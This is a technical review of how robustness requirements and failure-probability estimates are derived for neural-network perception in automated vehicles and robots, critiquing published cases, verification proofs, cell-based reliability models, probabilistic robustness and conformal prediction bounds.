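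Pai does not say how large either part should be, and the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ does not determine their sizes. He suggests expressing the first part in terms of the relative frequency of abnormal inputs that lead to failures, and leaves its relationship to existing robustness measures for future work.

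## How robustness requirements are written in published cases

Engineers have no accepted formula for deriving robustness requirements from a failure budget. Instead, they base their figures on sources such as braking distances, expert judgement, human eyesight and tests of the network itself. A simple way to check whether a figure was derived from the accident target is to ask whether it would change if a regulator made the target ten times stricter.

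### From missed stop signs to a detection rate

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, works through an example in which a camera and a neural network detect stop signs for an automated vehicle. It traces the requirements from the whole vehicle down to a test in fog. The example illustrates a process, so a missing number is not evidence that a real car is unsafe.

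| Step | Figure | Basis | Would a stricter accident target change it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted missed signs per 1,000 miles | None given | Safety analysis of the vehicle | Yes |
| Permitted probability of missing one sign | None given | Permitted misses divided by signs expected | Yes |
| Frames with a correct detection | 95% within 80 m of the sign | Frame rate, decision rule, speed and braking, with no calculation shown | The 95% should, the 80 m hardly |
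| Mean average precision, a combined score | At least 0.90 | An acceptable trade-off between kinds of error | No rule given |
| Conditions in which the score must hold | A list of weather, lighting and damage | Operational design domain and known weaknesses of networks | No |
| Haze that the network withstands | 0.5 | Test of the chosen network | No |

Only the division by the number of signs is arithmetic. The haze level is measured, and the 95 per cent, the 0.90 and the list of conditions rest on judgement.

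Hawkins does not give the speed or braking he assumed for the 80 metres, but another engineer could fairly easily fill them in and check the result. For example, a car that takes one second to confirm a sign and then brakes at 3 m/s² can stop within 80 metres from about 69 km/h. Nobody can check the 95 per cent this way, because he doesn't state how many detections the vehicle needs before it acts.

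As with Pai's sign detector, an average over frames can hide signs that the network never detects. If the car approaches at constant speed, a network that misses each sign for the first 4 of the 80 metres and then detects it in every frame meets the 95 per cent requirement. A network that never detects 5 signs in 100 also meets it, provided it detects the other 95 in every frame.

Two further requirements accompany this one. The network must correctly report no stop sign in more than 99 per cent of frames without one, because false detections can cause needless braking and rear-end collisions. At ten frames per second, that would still allow nearly six false detections a minute, so the rest of the system must filter out almost all of them. The network must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

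### What mean average precision leaves out

Hawkins combines the three requirements into one score, *mean average precision*. A detector attaches a confidence to every box it draws, and developers choose the confidence above which a box counts as a detection. If they lower it, the detector finds more of the real signs, so recall rises, but it usually reports more false ones as well, so precision falls. A box is correct only if it overlaps the true box by enough. Developers measure the overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and often require at least 0.5. Average precision is then the area under the curve of precision against recall:

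AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Here p(r) is the precision at recall r, or zero if the detector never reaches that recall. Mean average precision is the average of AP over all object classes.

Averaging a detector's scores over classes can hide total failure on one of them. If a detector scores 0.93 on 42 kinds of traffic sign and zero on stop signs, its mean is still 0.91. Hawkins avoids this by applying the limit to stop signs alone, but the score still combines missed signs and false alarms. One detector might find 90 per cent of the signs without any false alarms and never find the rest. Another might find every sign, but with one in ten of its boxes false at every confidence level. Both have an AP of 0.90, but the first would let a car drive through stop signs, while the second would make it brake for other objects, such as advertising boards.

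The first detector also has a recall of 0.90, which fails the 95 per cent requirement that the score is supposed to represent. A threshold of 0.90 is therefore not enough on its own, and Hawkins writes that developers must justify that it satisfies all three requirements. For position, he asks them to show that a box bad enough to fail the score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. This seems to be the wrong way round, because the score protects the limit only if every box that breaks the limit also fails the score.

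That is hard to achieve with a loose overlap rule. A box with the right centre but only 71 per cent of the true width and height has an overlap of 0.5. If the car estimated distance from box size alone, it would place a sign that is 80 metres away at 113 metres.

The score also depends on the proportion of test images that contain a sign. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of signs and reports a false one in 1 per cent of empty frames. In a test with 100 sign frames and 100 empty ones, it makes 95 correct detections and 1 false one, so its precision is 0.99. On a road where one frame in 100 shows a stop sign, the same detector makes 95 correct detections and 99 false ones in 10,000 frames, so its precision is 0.49. Hawkins's verification set contains extra images from the extremes of weather and lighting, which is a sensible way to look for faults, but a score on such a set does not give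 an error rate on the road.

Going back to recall alone would not solve the problem either. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite work by Berry showing that high or low recall does not translate directly into safe or unsafe operation. With separate limits, developers could at least see how often signs are missed and tighten the limit on misses when the accident target changes.

### The same score in rain, fog and glare

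To meet the robustness requirement, the score of 0.90 must hold across a list of conditions. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high. Glare can be absent or come from one of three angles, and the light can be normal, bright or dark. The hidden portion of the sign can be 0, 10 or 50 per cent, and damage to the sign ranges from none to severe. Together these make 1,728 combinations.

Hawkins asks for data on every viable combination. His data set has about 52,000 images from German roads in 43 classes, an average of about 1,200 per class, which is fewer than the number of combinations. Too few of the images show heavy rain, so he adds synthetic ones, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog. He gives no physical units for the levels of rain and fog, so two teams could disagree about whether a given downpour is "high".

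For fog, testers use DeepCert, a method that combines tests with formal verification, to add more and more artificial haze to the images until the score falls below 0.90. The chosen network's score stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins does not convert this level into a visibility in metres. Nobody derived the 0.5 from what the vehicle needs. It measures what this network can do, and a different network would have produced a different number.

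Hawkins suggests that such findings may lead developers to renegotiate the system's requirements, for example by letting it operate only up to a certain level of fog. The robustness result then determines the conditions in which the vehicle may drive. This is a legitimate way to limit risk, but someone still has to know how much fog the system can safely handle.

An invented calculation shows how the accident target could supply that answer. Suppose the vehicle may miss 1 stop sign in 10,000, misses 1 in 20,000 in clear air, and meets 2 per cent of its signs in fog. If q is the permitted probability of missing a sign in fog, then

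0.98 × 0.00005 + 0.02 × q ≤ 0.0001

so q is at most 0.00255, or about 1 sign in 390. Developers would test the whole detection system in thicker and thicker fog until it reached that rate, and the vehicle would have to stop operating in anything thicker. If the regulator made the target ten times stricter, the clear-air misses alone would exceed it. Developers would first have to improve the network in good weather, and only then could they calculate a new limit for fog. The calculation needs the frequency of fog and a miss rate per sign, neither of which appears in the stop-sign example.

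### Pedestrians at a crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) give more of their reasons in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They start from the rule that a car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. This rule includes no target accident rate that could change the figures in the requirements derived from it.

Gauerhof and colleagues require the car to identify pedestrians on or within a metre of the crossing from 50 metres away. They base this distance on comfortable braking from 60 km/h, which they take to be a loss of about 20 km/h per second on a damp road. At that rate, the car stops in three seconds and about 25 metres. The 50 metres would fit a gentler rate of 10 km/h per second, or the original rate with 1.5 seconds for the system to react before braking. If the distance is a mistake, it makes the requirement stricter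 than necessary.

Gauerhof and colleagues require that the network miss a pedestrian in no more than 1 of 5 frames. They explain that the car's limited computing power may prevent the network from finding every object in every frame, and that the next component ignores changes lasting a single frame. The limit therefore comes from the hardware and software around the network. Unlike Hawkins's 95 per cent, it applies to each object, so a network that misses one pedestrian in twenty in every frame would fail. But they do not fix the length of the sequence over which misses are counted, so a pedestrian could go undetected for two seconds straight in a ten-second sequence without breaking the rule. At 60 km/h, the car would travel 33 metres in that time.

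The network must also locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, which Gauerhof and colleagues consider a sufficient safety margin. The remaining two requirements concern robustness, and neither contains a number. The network must perform as required in every situation within the operational design domain, which here is British roads in daylight and variable weather. It must also perform as required when defined component failures occur, such as scratches on the lens.

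They then trained a network on JAAD, a public collection of street videos from North America and Eastern Europe, and tried to check it. They measured the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-alarm rates. It was 29 per cent for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels, and 8 per cent for those between 100 and 200. Distant pedestrians are small in the image, so the network performed poorly where the 50-metre requirement matters most.

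They could not assess the limit of 1 frame in 5 because they had no system for running the network on tracked sequences. They also could not assess either robustness requirement, because most of the videos came from a single location and no model of lens wear existed. They did have results for snow, where the miss rate for unobstructed pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels was lower, at 39 per cent. But the videos showed snow only on the ground, not falling. A requirement for robustness "in snow" would have to specify whether it covers lying snow, falling snow or both.

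*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to specify the conditions, by listing the camera faults under which the 50-metre requirement must still hold. Experts start from 30 known sources of degradation, remove those that do not affect the image, give the others discrete levels, and discard impossible combinations. For faults that arise in use, such as dirt, impact and scratches, 108 combinations remain, and each becomes a requirement.

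The levels depend on expert judgement, and the experts in the paper's example are assumed. Some levels are also defined circularly. A scratch is "low" if the network can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs object detection, so a requirement to keep detecting pedestrians through a "high" scratch contradicts the definition. A developer could avoid this by defining the levels physically, for instance by the share of the lens that scratches cover. The method does not account for how often each fault occurs, so it cannot incorporate a failure budget.

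### Human eyesight as the reference

Hawkins writes that the network should be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog, but gives no results for human drivers. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, collected results for people recognising cars. They propose that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's.

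They selected eight changes, including frost, blur, brightness and noise, with the help of a checklist of hazards in computer vision. To compare different changes on one scale, they used an existing measure of image quality, visual information fidelity (VIF), which is 1 for an image as good as the original:

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

Hu and colleagues set Δᵥ to 0 if people could not see the change or if it improved the image. About 2,000 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it contained a car. Each kind of change had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image, which made 80,000 judgements. Hu and colleagues then looked for the value of Δᵥ at which people's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount.

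People kept their accuracy up to a Δᵥ of 0.98 for blur, 0.91 for noise, 0.87 for brightness and 0.84 for frost, but only up to 0.48 for random colour changes. The limit for frost dropped to 0.61 with smaller, blurrier images from another data set, so each limit applies only to images similar to those in the experiment.

Each of these limits sets an accuracy requirement that the network be at least as accurate on images altered within the tolerated range as on the originals. Hu and colleagues also require the network's answers to be as consistent across a tolerated range as they are for the smallest changes. They estimated separate limits for this requirement from how consistently people answered. For changes in image contrast, the consistency limit was 0.28 and the accuracy limit was 0.77. Like local robustness, the consistency requirement compares the network's outputs with each other, not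 with the correct answers, but it covers visible changes and averages over them.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, though the shortfalls were often small. With added noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, fell from 99.53 to 99.08 per cent. That nearly doubles its errors, but the difference is smaller than its statistical uncertainty. The test is also demanding by design, because a network whose accuracy did not change would usually fail it. To pass, a network has to be clearly more accurate on the altered images, or the testers have to use enough images to remove almost all the uncertainty.

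This approach bases robustness requirements on something independent of the network, which is an advantage over the haze level of 0.5. But it sets only the range of conditions, not the permitted error rate, so a network that is wrong on 40 per cent of both the original and the frosted images still preserves its accuracy. Hu and colleagues also sampled all strengths of each change evenly, although they acknowledge that heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics.

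These limits are based on human eyesight, so making the accident target ten times stricter would not change them. The approach fits better with rules that compare an automated vehicle with a competent driver, but accidents depend on more than recognition, including whether drivers slow down in fog or look at their phones. Drivers also usually have longer than 200 milliseconds, so they may tolerate even more than the experiment suggests.

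### Recent cases with a risk figure

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, contains both a robustness threshold and a risk figure. Its example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception module has to recognise whether the car is on a motorway, because a similar road may run close beside it.

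The module's accuracy must fall by less than 1 per cent when satellite positioning is off by up to 5 metres, the camera image is blurred or noisy, or there is light to moderate rain or fog. Abbaspour and colleagues do not explain why they chose 1 per cent. In normal conditions the module must be right at least 99 per cent of the time, so a fall of one percentage point could double its error rate.

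They also permit no more than one false classification in ten hours and require the module to compute its confidence at least five times a second. If each computation counts as a classification, the module makes 180,000 in ten hours at that rate, and 99 per cent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The ten-hour limit is far stricter and much closer to a failure rate. At 100 km/h, it allows one error per 1,000 km.

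Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a risk target. To meet it, other safeguards would have to prevent 999 of every 1,000 errors from becoming such an event, and they do not calculate whether the safeguards would. They propose a feedback loop in which developers estimate the remaining risk from tests across many scenarios, compare it with the target and tighten the requirements if it is too high, for example by raising the confidence the module needs from 0.80 to 0.85. A stricter target would then change the thresholds, but only after testing. The paper describes the loop without running it, and its examples of tightening do not include the 1 per cent figure.

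Other recent work sets only a qualitative goal. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates the risks of perception networks in automated driving and turns them into safety goals. For images manipulated by an attacker, the goal is to ensure that the network is robust, but the paper doesn't specify a size of change or a success rate for this goal.

None of these cases from 2025 and 2026 derives a robustness threshold from a risk figure, although companies may have done so in unpublished work. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, writes that such a derivation would need to take the size of the changes from the system's specifications, match their probabilities to the operational profile, and count an error only if it corresponds to a system failure. Zhao points to some initial attempts, but calls a rigorous method an open research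 question and says the field still needs case studies that go all the way from the network to the system.

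## What proofs of robustness say about failure probability

The published cases start with the vehicle but don't carry the accident target through to a robustness threshold. Some researchers instead start with a mathematical proof about the network and try to work out how often the network will fail. Such a proof holds for every input it covers, but the failure probability also depends on the inputs the proof doesn't cover and on how often each input occurs.

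### How a verifier covers every nearby input

A *verifier* is a program that proves a statement about all inputs within a distance ε of a given one, which are far too many to test individually. It treats the network as a set of equations, adds the condition that no pixel may change by more than ε, and searches for a solution with a different label. If it can show that none exists, it has proved local robustness.

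A very small network with one input, x, and two internal units shows the steps. The first unit outputs x − 0.2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same with x − 0.5. The network subtracts the second output from the first and classifies the input as a stop sign if the result is positive. At x = 0.5 the result is 0.3, so the network classifies the input as a stop sign. The verifier must check whether the network gives the same answer for every x from 0.3 to 0.7.

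The quick method carries ranges through the network. The first unit's output lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the second's between 0 and 0.2, so the result lies between −0.1 and 0.5. This range neither proves nor disproves robustness, because −0.1 combines the lowest output of one unit with the highest of the other, and no single x produces both. A *complete* verifier then splits the problem into cases. For x up to 0.5, the second unit outputs 0 and the result is at least 0.1. Above 0.5, both units are active and the result is exactly 0.3. The result is positive in both cases, which proves local robustness at 0.5 for a distance of 0.2.

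Each unit that may be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Practical verifiers avoid splitting the problem into most of these cases, but network and input size remain their main limit.

A developer can also repeat the proof at different distances to search for the largest one at which it succeeds. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* calls this distance the critical ε and estimates a lower bound on it with a form of binary search. The critical ε in the small network is 0.3, because the result falls to zero at x = 0.2.

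Like the definition of local robustness, the proof does not depend on the correct label or on how likely the inputs are. If there were no stop sign, the same proof would show that the network is wrong everywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The distance also does not necessarily match any physical change. A cloud that darkens every pixel by 3 brightness steps moves an image outside a 2-step region, though a person would hardly notice the change.

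### Two networks on a line

An invented example shows how far robustness and reliability can diverge. Each input is a single number, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and all inputs have the same correct label. Network A is wrong on 1,000 evenly spaced intervals, each 10⁻⁹ wide. Network B is wrong on one interval 0.01 wide, away from 0 and 1.

| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure probability | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² |
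| Robust accuracy at distance 0.001 | 0% | 98.8% |

A's slivers are 0.001 apart, so every input is within 0.001 of one and no input counts as robust. In B, the only inputs that don't count as robust are those in the faulty interval or within 0.001 of either end, a total length of 0.012. B therefore scores as more robust than A, even though it fails 10,000 times as often.

The ranking also depends on the distance the tester chooses. At 10⁻⁶, A's robust accuracy is 99.8 per cent and B's is 99.0 per cent, and the two scores cross at about 5 × 10⁻⁶. A requirement that states only a robust accuracy could therefore favour either network, depending on the distance, which nobody has derived from the accident target.

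B would still be the better choice against an attacker, who could make A fail every time by shifting inputs by 0.001 but could make B fail on only 1.2 per cent of them. Weather and camera noise, by contrast, are not aimed at the slivers where errors occur. Zhao likewise links worst-case robustness to security and the probability of errors to safety. Researchers have measured on benchmarks how closely the distance to the nearest error tracks the error rate under noise in real networks.

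### When a bound does follow

A proof can limit the failure probability if it comes with two more facts. The label must be correct throughout each verified region, and someone must know what share of the operational profile the regions cover together. If that share is m, every failure must lie outside the regions, so

failure probability ≤ 1 − m

Overlaps between regions count only once. The bound is conservative because it treats every input outside the regions as a failure.

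For network A, a verifier could prove separately that the network is correct on each gap between slivers. The gaps cover all but a millionth of the inputs, so the bound on the failure probability is 10⁻⁶. For network B, proofs for the regions on either side of the faulty interval give a bound of 0.01. Both bounds equal the true failure probabilities. The proofs rank the networks correctly because the regions can be any size and each is weighted by the share of inputs it contains. Robust accuracy uses one fixed distance, so gaps that are too short for that distance add nothing to A's score.

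Robust accuracy gives an upper bound on the error rate, but a poor one. Robustly correct classifications are a subset of correct ones, so if the test images come from the operational profile, the error rate can't exceed 1 minus the robust accuracy, apart from sampling error. The bound is 100 per cent for A and 1.2 per cent for B, and ordinary accuracy on the same images gives better estimates of both error rates. A proof is useful only if it extends to inputs that nobody has tested.

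Verification could also reduce labelling, because a developer can estimate m by counting how many fresh images from the road fall in verified regions. These images need no labels, provided that the correct label is constant within each region. If about 30,000 independent images all fell inside verified regions, they would support a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ with 95 per cent confidence.

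Almost no real images would fall inside the region that a proof covers. Suppose a camera takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, each made up of 3,072 numbers, and its noise has a standard deviation of one brightness step in each number. If someone photographs a motionless scene twice, the probability that a given number differs by at most 2 steps is about 0.84, and the probability that all 3,072 do is about 10⁻²²⁸. A proof that covers changes of up to 2 steps from the first photograph would therefore almost certainly not cover the second.

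A distance of 8 steps would cover the noise almost every time. But if the camera moves by one pixel, values along the edge of a sign can change by dozens of steps. Adding more regions does not help much, because even if developers split each of the 3,072 numbers into only a dark and a bright half, the number of combinations would have 925 digits. Most combinations are meaningless speckle that the camera will never record, but nobody has a list of the ones it will record.

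*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) samples random inputs from the data distribution instead of covering the whole input space. It checks the local robustness of each sample and derives a lower bound on the robustness of new inputs at each level of the network's confidence. The bound holds with high probability, and the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of pixels in an image. Because the bound covers robustness and not correctness, a network that is confidently and consistently wrong can score well. Estimating a failure probability would still require labelled data.

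### Adding up the cells

A group at the University of Liverpool, working with the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, built a reliability model that combines robustness evidence with the operational profile. The group outlined the idea in 2020. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) turned it into a calculation. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended it to larger images and connected it to the safety analysis of a whole vehicle. The model estimates a network's actual error rate from evidence about the network, whereas Pai derives a permitted error rate from a failure budget.

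The quantity they want is the per-input error rate, written λ. They divide the input space into small cells that do not overlap. If wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network is wrong on an input from that cell, then

λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₙλₙ

This identity is exact, so the only difficulty is estimating its terms. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the steps on a challenge from the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in the unit square and has one of two labels, which could stand for red and green traffic lights.

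The two closest data points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so the cells are made 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 cells. No cell can then contain data points with both labels, and the correct label is assumed to be constant throughout each cell.

To calculate the weights wᵢ, they place a smooth hill of probability on each data point and add the hills together. Each cell's weight is the height of this sum at the cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area.

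They then need a correct label for each cell. A cell with data points takes their label. For an empty cell, they have the network classify random points in it and use the majority label. They set a cell's error probability to 1 if later data show that it contains both labels.

Finally, they draw random points in each cell and count how often the network disagrees with the cell's label. This gives λᵢ, and the weighted sum of the λᵢ gives λ. They also combine the variances of the estimates to calculate an upper confidence limit.

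A verifier can replace the random points in the last step. If it proves that the network is right on 80 per cent of a cell, and inputs are evenly spread within the cell, the cell's error probability λᵢ is at most 0.2. Both papers set λᵢ to the proven share itself, which must be a mistake, because a fully proven cell would then count as certain to fail. The coverage bound is the special case in which proven cells have λᵢ = 0 and all others have λᵢ = 1.

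### What the model found

Zhao and colleagues applied the model to the Siemens data, two synthetic data sets of the same kind, and the standard image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

| Data | Test error | Error averaged equally over cells | Error weighted by the profile (λ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
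| Synthetic, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the Siemens data, weighting by the operational profile raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.49 per cent, because the network's errors cluster near the boundary between the two labels, where inputs are also most frequent. For MNIST, the weighting lowers the estimate to about a third of its unweighted value.

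If the test points come from the operational profile, the test error directly estimates λ. On the Siemens data, it is nearly four times the model's estimate of 0.4891 per cent. The model's upper limit with 97.5 per cent confidence is only 0.4899 per cent. (That limit is consistent with the published table only if the column of variances actually contains standard deviations. If they are variances, the limit is about 0.88 per cent, still less than half the test error.) The confidence limit accounts for random variation in the estimates, but not for errors in the model's assumptions.

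The vote in empty cells may explain much of the gap. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong label wins the majority vote and is treated as correct, so the cell counts as free of errors. Sparser data leave more cells empty, which should make this problem worse. The table fits that pattern, since the test error is almost ten times λ for the sparse synthetic data and 1.5 times λ for the dense data. The smoothing of the profile could also contribute. On the Siemens data, the hills have a width setting of 0.2, or 50 cell widths, which spreads weight away from the boundary where errors are common.

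Zhao and colleagues instead see the low averages as a sign that these networks are robust, and λ as a middle value that reflects how the network will be used. They acknowledge that the vote is a strong assumption if the network does worse than random guessing in some regions, and suggest that people might have to label inputs there.

For the image datasets, the estimates are higher than the test errors because the network makes many mistakes on the random perturbations around each image. These mistakes count as failures only if a camera would produce such perturbations. At 0.43 seconds per cell, evaluating the 170,000 most probable cells for MNIST would take about 20 hours of computing. For CIFAR10, evaluating the 23,000 most probable cells at 6.74 seconds each would take about 43 hours.

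They left out all other cells. To turn the estimate into a safe bound, they suggest evaluating cells until they cover, for example, 99 per cent of the profile, and assigning the remaining cells an error probability of 1. Those remaining cells would then add 1 percentage point to λ. A developer who needs to show an error rate of 10⁻⁴ would have to evaluate cells covering more than 99.99 per cent of the profile, which brings back the problem of raising m.

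### The assumptions behind the sum

Every cell can have a single correct label only if there is a gap between the classes. Dong and colleagues cite research on real image collections in which images with different labels were always some distance apart, typically three to seven times the distances that robustness studies use. They believe every real classification task has such a gap, but they admit that it is hard to measure and suggest recalculating it as new data arrive.

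If the two classes touch, some cells must contain both. A boundary that runs from one side of the Siemens square to the other passes through at least 250 of the 62,500 cells, or 0.4 per cent of the area. That is nearly as large as the estimated error rate of 0.49 per cent, so how these cells are treated could change the result considerably.

The model also assumes that the data come from the operational profile. Developers often collect training data so that every class is equally common, which makes rare signs look frequent. Dong and colleagues propose correcting this with weights, simulated images and expert knowledge. The data for this step need no labels, so they are easier to collect. The profile could also be updated while the system is in use, with a detector to flag sudden changes.

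They assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely. This may be reasonable for slight sensor noise, but in their later version the regions around CIFAR10 images allow every pixel value to change by a tenth of its range, or about 25 brightness steps. Few cameras in normal use produce noise that strong. They write that the distribution in a cell would ideally reflect natural variations such as lighting.

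High-dimensional inputs such as images require a larger change of method. Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, then estimate in this smaller space how common similar images are. They use this estimate as the image's weight. They then choose k images at random from the data set, measure the error rate in a small region around each one, and take the weighted average of these rates.

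This procedure seems to count the profile twice. If the data set already reflects the profile, common conditions supply most of the images, and the weights then favour those images again. In a town with fog 10 per cent of the time, the detector that errs on 0.1 per cent of images in clear air and 2 per cent in fog has a true error rate of 0.29 per cent. If images of both kinds are equally spread out in the compressed space, the second weighting reduces the weight of fog from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent, and the estimate falls to 0.12 per cent. An unweighted average of the same regions would avoid this problem. Zhao and colleagues describe this average as a "naive" version of the model, since it requires the test set to match the operational profile.

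The estimates of the weights and of the error probabilities must also be independent of each other. Dong and colleagues say that this is hard to justify in practice and that they assume it largely to keep the mathematics manageable. They say the open problems include learning the profile from little data, finding the correct labels and sampling regions without bias, but they doubt that any other model achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions.

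### From cells to an underwater vehicle

Dong and colleagues use a simulated underwater robot to connect λ to the safety of a whole system. The robot has to inspect pipelines and similar equipment, keep a safe distance from them, and return to its dock. A neural network recognises six kinds of object in its camera images.

They begin with a *hazard and operability study*, in which experts ask what happens if each data flow in the system deviates in a certain way. The guide words for the flow from object detection to obstacle avoidance include "too late", "wrong value" and "no value". A misclassification gives a wrong value, which can lead to erratic navigation, an unsafe distance and a collision. The experts also record countermeasures, such as acoustic guidance.

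Each such chain of events becomes a path in a fault tree, with the loss of a safe distance at the top and misclassification among the basic events at the bottom. Engineers can assign a tolerable probability to the top event and try combinations of component failure rates that would achieve it. The rate for misclassification becomes the limit on λ. If the network exceeds this limit, the developers retrain it or change another component and repeat the calculation.

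The case stops without assigning any numbers to the tree. Dong and colleagues would set the target by comparison with human divers and remote operators, but they found that performance data for these groups may be lacking and urge the industry to collect it.

Invented numbers show how the last step would work. Suppose the robot may lose its safe distance on 1 mission in 1,000, classifies 200 images of nearby equipment per mission, and has acoustic guidance that fails to correct 1 misclassification in 100. Then

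200 × λ × 0.01 ≤ 0.001

so λ may be at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. This limit is safe even if misclassifications come in clusters, because the probability of at least one uncorrected error never exceeds the expected number of them. To demonstrate it by the conservative method, the evaluated cells would have to hold more than 99.95 per cent of the profile.

Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, for the underwater robot and for a small ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced λ for the underwater robot. For the ground vehicle, it lowered mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that a loss this large may reduce reliability even if the network becomes more robust. They express the relationship as reliability = generalisability × robustness, where generalisability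 means performance on new inputs. This formula is a rule of thumb, and the actual calculation is the weighted sum.

The model covers only classification. It would need separate measures for where an object is, when the network first detects it and whether the robot can track it. Dong and colleagues leave these to future work.

### Counting errors near an input

The error probability within a cell is closely related to *probabilistic robustness*. Local robustness fails if a single nearby input changes the output. Probabilistic robustness measures what share of random changes leave the network correct:

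PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y)

Here y is the correct label of x, and δ is a random change to x, drawn from a chosen distribution within a stated distance. Probabilistic robustness averages 99.9999 per cent for network A and about 99 per cent for network B, so this measure ranks them by how often they fail.

The definition has to compare the output with the correct label. Zhao instead compares it with the output at x, so network B scores well even where it is consistently wrong. If δ is uniform within 0.001, the output changes only near the two ends of B's faulty interval, and B's average score is 99.9 per cent even though it fails on 1 per cent of inputs. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the correct label in its formula.

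Even with the correct label, the average of PR(x) over the operational profile is the success rate on inputs with an extra change δ added, which is not quite the success rate in use. If the recorded images already contain camera noise, for example, the calculation adds more. The two rates agree only if the added changes barely alter the profile, or if the developer starts from clean images and adds changes as they really occur.

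Most studies have used simpler distributions. Of the 15 studies in Zhao's table, 12 use random pixel noise, two use visible changes such as rotation, one alters characters in a text, and none uses measured fog or dirt.

Within a region, researchers can estimate even very small error probabilities efficiently. Plain sampling needs at least a billion random changes to have a fair chance of seeing an error with a probability of 10⁻⁹. *Multilevel splitting* starts with a small set of random changes, finds how close to an error the closest tenth of them come, generates new changes at least that close, and repeats. Each step covers a factor of ten, so nine steps reach 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 changes per step, that takes on the order of 9,000 evaluations. The estimate is still only as realistic as the distribution of the changes δ, and a value of 10⁻⁹ around one image does not mean that the network fails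 once in a billion images on the road.

Developers can also train networks for probabilistic robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that enforces robustness to most changes but allows a small proportion to be misclassified, in order to lose less accuracy than worst-case training does. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and 7 data sets. In most cases, ordinary adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than the methods designed for it, with little or no extra effort. The specialised methods were more accurate on unaltered images and generalised better to new data, but gave less protection against worst-case changes.

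For a failure budget, accuracy on unaltered images may matter more than either robustness score. If 95 per cent of inputs are unaltered, losing 1 percentage point of accuracy on them raises the total error by 0.95 points. Robustness on the remaining 5 per cent would have to improve by 19 points to offset that loss.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) combines the two approaches by proving a lower bound on probabilistic robustness and deriving a training objective from it. Such a bound is closer to a failure probability than a worst-case proof is, but it applies to changes around given inputs, so developers still need to know how likely those inputs are in use.

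### Bounds from ranked test results

*Conformal prediction* gives statistical guarantees without assuming a particular distribution or knowing how the network works. A developer runs the network on k independent cases and gives each a score that is high when the network does badly. If a new case comes from the same distribution, its score R₀ is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. For a permitted failure probability δ, the developer can therefore choose a limit C from the ranked scores so that

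P(R₀ ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose a camera system makes 999 independent approaches to a stop sign, and each approach is scored by the longest time the system loses the sign. If the worst score is 0.8 seconds, the probability that the next approach is worse is at most 1 in 1,000. Since each score covers a whole approach, the images within an approach don't have to be independent.

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) explains that the probability is taken over both the new case and the cases used to set the limit. The guarantee therefore holds only on average over all the sets of 999 approaches that the developer might have recorded. For about 37 per cent of these sets, the true probability of a worse approach exceeds 1 in 1,000.

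*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found this effect in an experiment with failure predictors for robots. On average the predictors met the guaranteed bound, but many individual predictors violated it. A carmaker has one set of recordings and one vehicle design to approve, so a bound that holds on average gives it little assurance about that design.

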